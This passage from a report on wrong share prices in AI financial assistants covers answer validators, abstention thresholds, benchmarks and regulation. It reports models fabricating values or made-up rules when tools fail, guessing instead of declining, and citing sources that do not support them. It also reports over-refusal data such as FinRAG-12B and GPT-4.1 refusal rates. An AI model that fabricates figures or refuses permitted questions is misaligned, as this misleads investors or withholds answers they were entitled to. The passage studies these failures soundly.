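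If the share rises to $110 instead, the same mistake earns them $1,400. Investors who profit from a mistake are unlikely to complain, so most of these cases will not appear in complaint records.

When a wrong price puts an investor off buying, they can miss a gain without leaving any order in the broker's records. Suppose the assistant gives a price of $96 for an $80 share, and the investor decides that it is too expensive. If the share later doubles in price, they have missed a gain of $8,000 on 100 shares, and they may never learn that the price they were given was wrong. Live Science makes a similar point about retirement advice, which people may not be able to judge for years, if ever.

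A loss of a few hundred dollars is also rarely worth a lawsuit, and the user may have nowhere obvious to complain. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority notes in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it doesn't regulate general-purpose AI tools. Someone who loses money after acting on their answers may have no complaint against their broker, which carried out the order as instructed.

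Researchers could avoid several of these problems by using records like Mezzi's, which contain both the answers and the trades and don't depend on complaints. They could compare every share price in the answers with the market price at the time, then test whether investors who received a wrong price traded differently from those who received a right one. The test would also include people who decided not to buy.

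## Safeguards that supply figures from a price database and check them

Mistral-7B repeated ten share prices correctly when it was given the live quotes. An assistant in daily use also has to fetch the quote for the right share, use it before it goes out of date, and make sure the answer contains that price and no other. If any of these steps fails, the answer can still look like a correct one.

### What the system needs to record

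Suppose a user asks what a share in a British company costs. The system first has to turn the company's name into a particular listing, with an exchange and a currency. It then requests a quote and stores the reply with enough detail for a program to check the answer later. A good record might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Company and exchange | Example plc, London Stock Exchange |
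| Price | 450.00 |
| Currency and unit | Sterling, in pence |
| Measure | Last trade |
| Time of the trade | 14:16:05 |
| Time the system fetched it | 14:31:20 |
| Expires | 14:32:20 |
| Source | Name of the price service |

If the system looks up the wrong ticker, it probably won't get an error message, because most short tickers belong to some company. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes the same problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. The assistant once cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference looked valid.

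Jeffries then tested whether clearer labels would help. Three current models had to give a scan number when the tool's output contained only a document number. Nearly every answer was wrong without labels, and 94 per cent were still wrong when the output labelled the number as a document number. A label in the record therefore may not stop a model from using the wrong company's price. Using a program to compare the ticker in the record with the company in the question is safer.

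The source and time of each price should be stored in separate data fields, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends, because a model can fabricate a source that it writes as text. A program can look up a stored source and check whether it contains the price.

An expiry time limits how long a system can reuse a quote. FinVeriQA, the prototype built by Rajpurohit and colleagues, keeps everything it fetches in a shared memory for later questions, and quotes there expire after 60 seconds. The 60 seconds start when the quote arrives, not when the trade took place. The price in the table was already 15 minutes old on arrival, so it could be over 16 minutes old when it expires. The expiry also doesn't change an answer already on the screen, which will show the same price an hour later.

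Other kinds of data need an expiry time too. FinVeriQA keeps a company's "latest" filing indefinitely, so it could combine a one-minute-old price with last quarter's profit. The paper lists this fault as unresolved.

For signals such as support levels, the system also needs past prices on the same basis as the current one. A program can catch many missed stock splits by comparing the last stored close with the live quote. In the earlier worked example, these were $47.40 and $23.90, a ratio close to two. Shares rarely halve in value overnight, so the system should check for a split before it calculates anything.

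### When the price service returns something unusable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when a tool call fails. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for an exact value, such as a bank balance or a stock quantity in a warehouse, and made the tool's reply unusable every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning or attributed the missing value to a made-up rule.

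| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- |
| An error code or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the reply cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the required field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model handled failures well when the tool reported them. The highest rates in the table may overstate the danger, because answers that repeated the garbled or blacked-out text also counted as dishonest, and few users would mistake "#Zx!!" for a bank balance. An outdated value is more dangerous because it looks current.

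The test used fictional company systems and no share prices, but it suggests that a price service should return an error for an expired quote instead of sending the old price with a success code. Sethi and colleagues also found that adding a one-sentence instruction to state whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

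A tool can also work correctly but describe its result in a misleading way. The archive in Jeffries's study held 4,772 documents for 1920, but its search tool returned at most 20 and began its reply with "Found 20 document(s)". Models made false claims about totals in 62 per cent of their answers when given this output, and in none once the output stated how many documents it had left out. The improved output also contained some instructions, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement. A price tool with a similar limit could return 20 days of closing prices to a model that requested a year, and the model might then report the lowest of the 20 as the low for the year.

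### How FinVeriQA writes and checks an answer

FinVeriQA uses several programs and two AI models. A small model called Laya assigns each question to one of five routes. On the route for live prices, a program fetches the quote and Mistral-7B writes the answer. On the route for company accounts, programs load the figures, calculate the changes in Python and draw a chart before Mistral writes the answer.

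A system that sends a question to the wrong route can ruin the answer before it looks up any figures. When Rajpurohit and colleagues let Mistral choose the route, it sent "What is AMD's stock price right now?" to the one for company accounts, with a stated probability of 97 per cent. Laya sent all ten of their simple price questions to the right route. On a harder, mixed set of 60 questions, Laya got 51 right and Mistral got 31.

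Python stores each result as a numbered note, such as one recording that quarterly revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6 per cent from $6.60 billion. Mistral receives the notes and any relevant passages of text, with instructions to copy the numbers exactly and cite the notes and passages it uses. A program called the validator then accepts a draft *d* only if it meets two conditions, where *N* is the set of notes and *P* the set of passages:

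CitedIDs(d) ⊆ IDs(N ∪ P)

Numbers(d) ⊆ Numbers(N)

Every note or passage the draft cites must exist, and every number in the draft must appear somewhere in the notes. If a draft fails, Mistral writes another. If that fails too, the program discards it and fills in a fixed template from the notes, without using a language model.

The validator rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in the notes, so a number Mistral invents can pass only if it happens to match one there. But the validator doesn't check what the draft says about the number. Under the published conditions, a draft saying that revenue *fell* by 7.6 per cent would pass, and so would one that swapped the two quarters.

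### AMD's figures under Nvidia's name

On 6 November 2026, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked the prototype five questions through its web page. They used the full system, with routes and a validator, for two of the questions. One question was how Nvidia's revenue and profit margins had changed in the last quarter.

Laya chose the right route. Python calculated the changes correctly, as the researchers later confirmed by hand. The validator accepted Mistral's first draft, which put AMD's quarterly revenue at $7.10 billion, up 31.5 per cent from a year earlier. The figures came from a sample file.

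The researchers had not finished connecting the accounts route to real company filings, so the program loaded the sample file whichever company the user asked about. The chart was labelled "SAMPLE DATA", but the written answer wasn't. The answer also left out the margins, which the program couldn't calculate, and cited a passage that didn't contain the sentence attributed to it.

The other question was about the tone of Alphabet's annual report. FinVeriQA reused the AMD material from its memory and described it as Alphabet's. It had classified five passages as positive and three as negative, but its answer left this out and repeated the AMD revenue growth.

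Two answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and an unfinished prototype will have faults that a commercial product wouldn't. Live quotes take a separate path, so the sample file could not have caused a wrong share price. Still, the validator worked as designed both times, checking that the numbers had a source but not that the source was about the right company. The interface displayed a confidence of 0.87 for both questions, which referred only to the choice of route, but a user could easily take it as confidence in the answer.

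Rajpurohit and colleagues propose comparing the ticker on each note with the company in the question. This check would have stopped both answers, provided the sample notes carried AMD's ticker. They also propose checking that every cited passage supports its sentence and that the answer covers every part of the question. These two checks are harder to write as simple code because they depend on what the sentences mean.

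### A wrong figure in the shared evidence

A database can contain a wrong number about the right company. To test whether a check would catch this, Rajpurohit and colleagues took questions about company filings and multiplied the key figure in the passage given to the model by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27, leaving the rest of the passage unchanged.

They compared a check that looked for the answer's figure in the passage the model had read, much as FinVeriQA's validator does, with one that looked for it in the original, unaltered passage.

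| | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 60 | 40 |
| Correct with the original passage | 50% | 35% |
| Correct with the altered passage | 0% | 3% |
| Answers flagged by a check against the altered passage | 35% | 68% |
| Answers flagged by a check against the original passage | 77% | 90% |

(The bottom two rows are for answers based on the altered passage.)

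The check against the altered passage missed most of Mistral's errors because the passage contained the wrong number. Asking Mistral each question five times didn't help either, because it was given the same wrong number each time. Its answers agreed with one another about as often with the altered passage (59 per cent) as with the original (55 per cent).

The 77 and 90 per cent are upper bounds on what such a check could achieve in practice, because the researchers gave the checking program the passage they knew was correct. A working system would have to find a second source by itself, and it might find a figure for the wrong quarter or another copy of the same mistake. Two price services aren't independent if they buy their data from the same supplier. With live prices, two correct quotes taken a few seconds apart can differ. Requiring an exact match would therefore reject good answers,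 while allowing a difference of 1 per cent would let through many stale prices.

Even with the correct passage, the check missed 14 of Mistral's 60 wrong answers. The figure in each must have appeared somewhere in the original passage, perhaps as the result for another year. The results for unaltered passages suggest the same weakness, since half of Mistral's answers were wrong and Rajpurohit and colleagues report the same rate of undetected errors with either check as with none. Either the checks caught none of these errors or the researchers didn't apply them.

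Swapping the whole passage for a similar but irrelevant one did less harm, because Mistral then mostly declined to answer.

### Checking the calculation as well as the number

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a stricter way to check answers about company accounts. It relies on XBRL, a system of machine-readable labels that companies attach to the figures in their official filings. Each label identifies the measure, the period and the unit.

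To check an answer about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, VeriFin first has a language model propose which figures and formula are needed. A program then looks up the labelled values, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a documented definition, but never from the answer being checked. The correct total is $62,151 million, and an answer passes if it is within half a million dollars of that, to allow for rounding. VeriFin returns "verified" or "violated", or "abstain" when it can't establish the figures or the formula.

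This would catch several mistakes that FinVeriQA's validator misses. For example, an answer that gives last year's figure would fail because the period doesn't match, even though the figure is in the filing.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. For one set of 600 answers by Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. A language model acting as a judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

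The set of 600 questions suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built it from calculations declared in company filings, which are one of VeriFin's sources of formulas. VeriFin abstained more often on the other two sets. When checking answers from GPT-5.5, it reached a decision on 100 per cent of the questions in the 600-question set, but on only 70 and 80 per cent in the others.

VeriFin also rejects correct answers, for instance when it compares a 2025 figure with the 2026 accounts. These mistaken rejections matter more as models improve. GPT-5.5 got 597 of the 600 questions right without any checking. VeriFin stopped all three wrong answers but rejected 37 correct ones, so using it with GPT-5.5 would make sense only if a wrong answer did over 12 times as much harm as a needless rejection. The case for checking is much stronger for a small model with hundreds of wrong answers.

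*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a different system that also works on longer answers. It splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence for each one, and recalculates ratios and growth rates using a library of 47 formulas. It then rewrites any claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. About 4 per cent of the rewritten claims contained a new error.

FinGround detected 90.2 per cent of the false claims in a test set, but only 71.4 per cent of false values that were within 5 per cent of the truth. If the same is true of share prices, it would be weakest on prices that are only a day or so old, since yesterday's close is usually within 5 per cent of today's. It also raised false alarms over cautious wording, such as "approximately".

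Removing unsupported claims doesn't necessarily make more answers correct. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o and FinGround the same search results for one set of questions. A smaller share of FinGround's claims were unsupported (3.6 per cent, against 11.3 for GPT-4o), but it got slightly fewer answers right (75.1 per cent, against 75.8). Guo and colleagues also warn that a "supported" claim is only one that agrees with its source, which may itself be wrong.

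Neither system can check a current share price, since both rely on company filings.

### Language models as judges

Yadav and colleagues tested whether a second language model could catch errors of meaning by judging the first model's answers. They used 162 answers from their first mutual-fund study, each based on a single vaguely labelled record. Of these, 44 attached the user's label to the wrong figure, and another 52 answered a different reading of the question without saying so. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's results as the judge.

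| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Mislabelled figures identified, of 44 | Wrong answers passed, of 96 | Acceptable answers rejected, of 61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| The data and the meaning of each field | 40 | 42 | 17 |
| The data, the meaning of each field and what the user meant | 40 | 0 | 23 |

The judge identified far more mislabelled figures when it knew what each field meant. In all 42 wrong answers that it passed in the middle row, the model had chosen another reading of the question without saying so. The judge had some reason to pass these, since they did answer the question as worded. Telling it what the user meant solved this, but a judge in a real product wouldn't have that information. Even the judge in the middle row rejected over a quarter of the acceptable answers, which would annoy users if the product withheld them.

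A simpler program, which checked whether every percentage in an answer appeared in the tool's output, passed 31 of 35 misleading answers about monthly investments. The percentages were real, but they described a lump-sum investment.

Yadav and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors with a prompt that made a small model compare the question with the data before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. However, plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to 0, and the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1.

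The question a judge is asked also affects which errors it catches. Jeffries gave judges 46 false answers that models had written about the archive. When judges saw only the tool's output, they accepted nearly all of the answers, whether they were asked "is it supported?" or "is it correct?". Adding the missing facts lowered acceptance to 61 per cent when the question was about support and to zero when it was about correctness. A judge asked only about support may reasonably ignore facts from elsewhere, so a judge that checks prices should be given a fresh quote and asked whether the price is correct.

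Different judges also score the same document differently. Ahuja had four models score banking documents on how useful they would be for making a decision. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this was close to the highest for any of the seven qualities scored. All four judges still ranked the same model last, so their scores may be consistent enough to compare models but not to approve a single answer.

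### Market data in consumer assistants

Brokers have begun to connect their own systems to consumer assistants, adding to the financial data services that ChatGPT, DouBao and YuanBao already use. In September 2026, the Indian broker Bajaj Broking (2026) announced a ChatGPT plug-in that shows customers live market quotes and their own holdings, orders, profits and losses. In November, VT Markets (2026) launched a connection that brings its market insights into ChatGPT and Claude. These insights could be commentary rather than quotes, so the connection may not give the assistants a price for every share a user might ask about.

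Professional products are a poor guide to what retail investors get. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) describes a product that OpenAI developed with Morgan Stanley and is selling to big banks. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription may not have the same data.

It is difficult to establish how delayed the prices in consumer assistants are or which exchanges they cover, even when they are announced as "live". A broker's connection probably covers the shares its customers can trade, and it has the advantage that the quote comes from the firm that will carry out the order. But an assistant with a price feed may still search the web for a share the feed doesn't cover.

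A user can check whether an assistant's prices are delayed by comparing them with the broker's own screen while the market is open, preferably for a share whose price is changing quickly. This is more reliable than asking the assistant how old its price is, which may not help because the model could make up the time. If the assistant repeatedly shows the price from 15 minutes ago, its feed is probably delayed. The user would have to repeat the test for foreign or rarely traded shares, since a feed can be live for one exchange and delayed or missing for another.

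## Refusals, warnings and legal responsibility

When a price feed fails or does not cover the share a user asks about, the assistant can give the best figure it has, ask the user a question, or decline. Declining avoids a possible error but may withhold a correct figure, so the best choice depends on how likely the figure is to be right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### When an answer is worth giving

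Suppose a correct figure is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs them c, and declining neither helps nor hurts them. If the figure has a probability p of being right, the average value of answering is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only when:

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong price does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should answer only when it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

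The threshold can be much higher for someone about to trade. A correct price might save them a minute's work worth $1, while a wrong one might cost them $100, so the threshold would be 99 per cent. Someone who is just curious loses almost nothing either way.

Declining can also inconvenience the user, who then has to look elsewhere. If d measures that inconvenience, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (b + c). With b = 1, c = 4 and d = 1, it is 60 per cent instead of 80. For the current price of a well-known share, d is small, because any broker's screen shows it. It is larger for a figure such as a small company's debt three years ago, so an assistant has less reason to guess the price than the debt.

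The formula treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but an error of one cent in a share price rarely matters. A share price should count as wrong only if the error is large enough to change what the user does.

### Coverage and accuracy

When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy has two parts. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions it answers correctly.

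*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. Half of the questions were about market data. The models had no access to search. They had to pick one of four options in one version of the test, and could also answer "IDK" ("I don't know") in the other.

The last three columns below show each model's score per 100 questions in the second version. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses zero, one or four points, depending on the column.

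| Model | Correct when it had to choose | Coverage with IDK | Selective accuracy | Score, errors cost 0 | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.6% | 98.4% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 12.6% | 75.6% | 9.5 | 6.4 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 36.3% | 52.2% | 18.9 | 1.5 | −50.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 17.1% | 57.0% | 9.8 | 2.5 | −19.4 |
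| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 15.4% | 69.9% | 10.8 | 6.2 | −7.6 |

Terra ranks first if errors carry no penalty, Sol ranks first by a small margin if an error cancels out a correct answer, and Astra ranks first if an error loses four points. With the four-point penalty, Astra is the only one of the five that scores higher than a model that never answers.

Astra could have scored 53.8 per cent by having about a 54 per cent chance of being right on each question, or by knowing 38.4 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest, since a quarter of the guesses would have been right. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it should decline every question in the first case but answer 38 per cent of them in the second. A developer therefore can't use the average score to decide whether the model should answer a particular question.

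The average also combines months that the model's training data covered with months that it didn't. Li and colleagues estimate that Astra's accuracy on financial facts reached its low point in June 2026, two months after the cutoff OpenAI gives. Astra was therefore probably much more likely to be right about a fact from January than about one from September.

The same applies to tests with web search. The best models found about 76 per cent of LiveSearch's figures, just below an 80 per cent threshold. But a model may be almost certain to find a large company's closing price and much less likely to find a small company's trading volume, so it shouldn't refuse both requests.

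Astra probably declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. The prompt told models that they had no search or tools and should use IDK only when "the available information is insufficient". Astra may have taken "available information" to mean the text of the prompt. GPT-4 was also very cautious in 2023, when it declined every price question it was asked, but Astra's few answers show that it could identify some questions it could answer correctly.

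Guessing works even less well without multiple-choice options. A model that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time, but it will almost never guess a share price correctly to the cent.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on the usual marking scheme, which deducts no points for a wrong answer. With c = 0, the threshold c / (b + c) is also zero, so a model should guess however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

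They argue that adding web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when a search finds no clear answer, while admitting failure earns nothing.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would explain that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the rule above with b = 1, so a threshold of 80 per cent means a deduction of four points. Some exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

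Kalai and colleagues want to change the mainstream tests, because developers can ignore a separate test for false statements if improving on it lowers their mainstream scores. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows in an experiment how this could happen. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

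| Model | Correct, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores and may be a point out because of rounding.)

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third of Claude's. But every model also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who added the safeguard would see its model fall in any ranking based on accuracy alone.

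The researchers also ran a version in which they told the models the scoring rules. The models declined more often as the penalty for a mistake rose, and the safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, however, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Having the model answer twice helps only when its errors vary. It wouldn't catch a stale price that the model reads from the same page both times. Similarly, asking Mistral-7B five times didn't help when the passage it was given contained a wrong number.

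The paper acknowledges that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be. A person who types "Nvidia price?" doesn't say whether they are about to trade. A developer could set a high threshold for all current prices, but the model would then sometimes withhold a figure that was good enough for a curious user.

The *FinCutBench* results suggest that marking schemes can't fully explain how often models decline to answer. Four OpenAI models declined between 64 and 96 per cent of the same questions, although all of them were released while most popular tests gave no credit for declining. A developer can resist the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

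Rewarding "I don't know" during training is one way to teach a model when not to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Its experiments include maths problems, whose answers don't go out of date, so a model trained this way might still give an old price from its training data as if it were current.

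### When some of the information is missing

*RealFin* (2026) tested models on financial exam questions after removing a fact needed to answer each one and replacing the correct option with "None of the above". Models often chose a specific option anyway, in effect assuming the missing fact. If the original answer had stayed among the options, a lucky assumption would have earned full marks. An investor who asks whether a $40 share is cheap without giving the company's profits also leaves out a necessary fact.

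A page that contains part of the answer can be riskier than one that contains none. In *CLADE* (2026), models read either a page with nothing about the answer or a page that gave only its general category. The table shows how often three small models declined to answer.

| Model | Page with nothing about the answer | Page with only the general category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
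| OLMo 2 | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| Granite | 75.0% | 43.3% |

Between 84 and 95 per cent of the models' answers were correct when the page named the exact answer, compared with 46 to 59 per cent when it gave only the category. The category-only questions were also harder without any page. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect almost disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B but remained on average across the three models. An article reporting that a share "fell to a two-year low" without giving the price could have the same effect on a model looking for a figure.

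*FinExam-10K* (2026) tried to detect missing information in questions before the model answered. About half of the 1,199 exam questions lacked something needed for the answer. A detector flagged 99.33 per cent of these, but it also flagged 53.3 per cent of the complete questions.

When the model answered every question, it got 57.55 per cent right. When it answered only the questions that the detector passed, its accuracy rose to 85.92 per cent, but it answered only 23.7 per cent of all the questions. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 right and 3 wrong answers instead of 58 right and 42 wrong. The detector therefore prevented about 39 wrong answers but also blocked about 37 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a correct one does good.

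The tradeoff would be worse on the full set of questions. Only about a quarter of those are incomplete, so the detector would prevent fewer errors and block more good questions.

A developer might instead ask the model how sure it is and apply the 80 per cent rule to its reply. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a model's stated confidence unreliable. It also cites evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of declining when the supplied text is insufficient, and that small models sometimes decline or make mistakes even when the text is sufficient. GPT-4o's confidence in the share prices it recalled was also uninformative.

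Current prices are an easier case because the assistant's software can estimate the chance of an error from the source of the figure. A fresh quote for the right ticker is nearly always correct, but a price from the model's memory is almost certainly out of date. The software can therefore block any current price that isn't supported by a recent quote, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

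### What caution costs

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant trained to decline questions it lacks the information to answer. Some of its training examples paired a customer's question with passages that were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, and gave "I don't know" as the correct reply. The researchers varied the share of these examples from 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. They found that 22 per cent worked best and that above 26 per cent the model declined too many questions it could have answered.

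They then tested three models on 258 questions from three financial institutions. The original model declined to answer 4.3 per cent of them, their trained version 12.0 per cent and GPT-4.1 20.2 per cent. They call the original model's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's "overrefusal", but a refusal rate alone can't show either. If a fifth of the questions had no answer in the passages, a rate of 20 per cent would be about right.

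A version of the assistant trained in the same two stages declined 13.2 per cent of the questions, or about 34. Of those refusals, 56 per cent were correct, so it could have answered about 15 of the questions it declined. The model did much worse when trained on all the data at once, declining 46.5 per cent of the questions, and only 39 per cent of those refusals were correct.

At a large US credit union, the trained assistant resolved 84.5 per cent of sampled queries, compared with 77.4 per cent for the model it replaced. A query can count as resolved even if the customer later discovers that the answer was wrong. Customer satisfaction didn't change significantly. The assistant is a commercial product used by more than 40 financial institutions.

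An assistant can also ask a question instead of declining. Yadav and colleagues tested a data-checking prompt with which a small model gave far fewer wrong answers, but the model mostly asked questions and gave no plainly correct answers. It asked an unnecessary question in 21 of 53 cases where the data contained the right figure with a clear label.

Yadav and colleagues compared this prompt with having no check and with asking the user every time. The prompt was the best of the three only if a needless question was rated between half as bad as a wrong answer and about equally bad. Asking every time was better if needless questions were rated less bad than that, and having no check was better if they were rated worse. A single needless question is much less harmful than a wrong tax figure, which seems to favour asking every time, but users might stop using an assistant that never answers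 directly.

They suggest that the assistant should first use what it already knows about the investor. If the request is still ambiguous, it should say which interpretation it chose and mention the main alternatives. It should ask for clarification only when it has no basis for choosing, and decline when the data can't answer the question. For a share price, it could give the last trade in London with its time and currency, which is more useful than asking which of several prices the user wants.

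Some assistants decline a whole type of question, as FinVeriQA does with requests for advice on whether to buy, sell or hold a share. It uses Laya, the small model that also chooses the route, to detect these requests, but Rajpurohit and colleagues tested three language models on the same task.

| Model | Advice requests caught, of 8 | Harmless questions refused, of 52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 4 |
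| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 4 | 1 |

Four of Mistral-7B's eight refusals were mistakes, and it let through four of the eight requests it should have stopped. With only eight such requests, its true success rate at stopping them could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. Simple keyword rules can also refuse questions by mistake. An early version refused questions about "share buybacks", in which a company buys its own shares, because the phrase contains the word "buy".

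Even a perfect screen for advice requests would do little about wrong prices. "What is AMD's stock price right now?" isn't a request for advice, so the screen should let it through, and a user who gets a stale price in reply can make a bad decision based on it. Refusing to recommend shares may protect a company from giving advice it has no licence to give, but users still need accurate prices.

### Warnings and timestamps

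Developers commonly warn users that answers may be wrong. In its December 2024 terms of use, for example, OpenAI tells users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice.

Surveys suggest that many investors know AI can be wrong. Katten, a law firm, describes a survey of 666 British investors aged 18 to 40 by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. In it, 56 per cent trusted AI tools for help with investing, compared with 47 per cent for television and radio and 46 per cent for the press. The FCA reports that 73 per cent knew AI can give inaccurate information and 86 per cent understood the need to check its sources. Yet 38 per cent thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what AI tells them.

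At least 11 per cent of the investors knew that AI can be wrong and still thought it acceptable to rely on it alone, because the two groups' shares, 73 and 38 per cent, add up to 111. At least 24 per cent understood that they should check sources but still thought it acceptable to rely on AI alone. These investors would learn nothing new from a general warning.

The survey recorded opinions, and people may be more careful with their own money. But telling participants in the index-fund experiment that the bank had an interest in their choice made no detectable difference either. That warning was about motives, not old data, so the result is only indirect evidence.

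A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help the user tell a correct figure from a wrong one. If an assistant gets 95 out of 100 answers right, all 100 carry the same warning. Users who check a few prices and find them correct may reasonably start to ignore the warning.

A timestamp such as "Last trade $80.00, 14 March" lets someone reading in November see that the price is old. The general warning "prices may be delayed" doesn't, because it isn't tied to a particular figure. The software should copy the time of the trade from the price service's record.

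A timestamp works only if the user notices it and knows what it means. Researchers could test this by giving people the same stale price with no label, a general warning or a timestamp, and recording how many check the price before placing an order. The test should also include correct prices, because a label that makes people check everything would slow them down without helping them tell which prices are stale.

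### Who is responsible in Britain

Under British rules, responsibility depends largely on who provides the assistant. The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, but Katten notes that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under its rules.

An investor who gets a wrong price from their broker's own assistant can complain to the broker and, if that fails, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. This route isn't open to an investor who gets the same price from a general chatbot. Regulated firms must also keep their communications clear, fair and not misleading, whether or not the price counts as advice.

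In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44 per cent wrongly believed that financial information generated by AI is regulated, and 32 per cent thought they could get compensation through the ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if AI advice went wrong. The scheme mainly pays customers of financial firms that have collapsed, so even the broker's customer couldn't normally use it to recover a trading loss.

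In other research published by the FCA, only 40 per cent of consumers recognised that they would have no formal way to seek redress after acting on advice from a general-purpose AI tool. The other 60 per cent may include people who didn't know whether they could seek redress, as well as people who expected to be compensated.

The boundary of regulated advice is controversial because a general chatbot can give much the same answer as a product designed for investors. Professional Adviser's opinion article *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* disputes the FCA's position that users of general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. It tests that position by asking several widely available models for financial advice. The disagreement is over whether a tool's legal status should depend on what it was built for or on the answers it gives.

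A test based on a product's purpose is easier to apply, because a regulator can examine the product without reading millions of conversations. But it would miss general tools that people use for investment advice. A test based on the answers would cover those tools, but developers might then make their models refuse ordinary questions about shares to avoid needing a licence.

In a July report, Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, urged the regulator to consider regulating models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Štandard's *UK Regulator Weighs AI Rules for Financial Advice* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports that the FCA gave itself three to six months to decide whether its rules need to cover general-purpose models.

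### The EU, the United States and India

In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates securities regulation in the EU, told investment firms that their existing duties to clients apply when they use AI. Management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, took a similar position in its Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024. FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools a broker buys from another company. A broker must therefore supervise its messages to customers even when a chatbot writes them.

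Yadav and colleagues cite a February 2025 regulation from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, that makes regulated firms responsible for the output of their AI tools. They also cite a separate restriction on execution-only platforms, which carry out customers' mutual fund orders but may not give advice. Such a platform could break the rules if its assistant recommended a fund, even if every figure was correct.

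These rules apply to financial firms and don't by themselves make the developer of a general chatbot responsible for a wrong share price. The product liability directive that the EU adopted in 2024 covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a trading loss.

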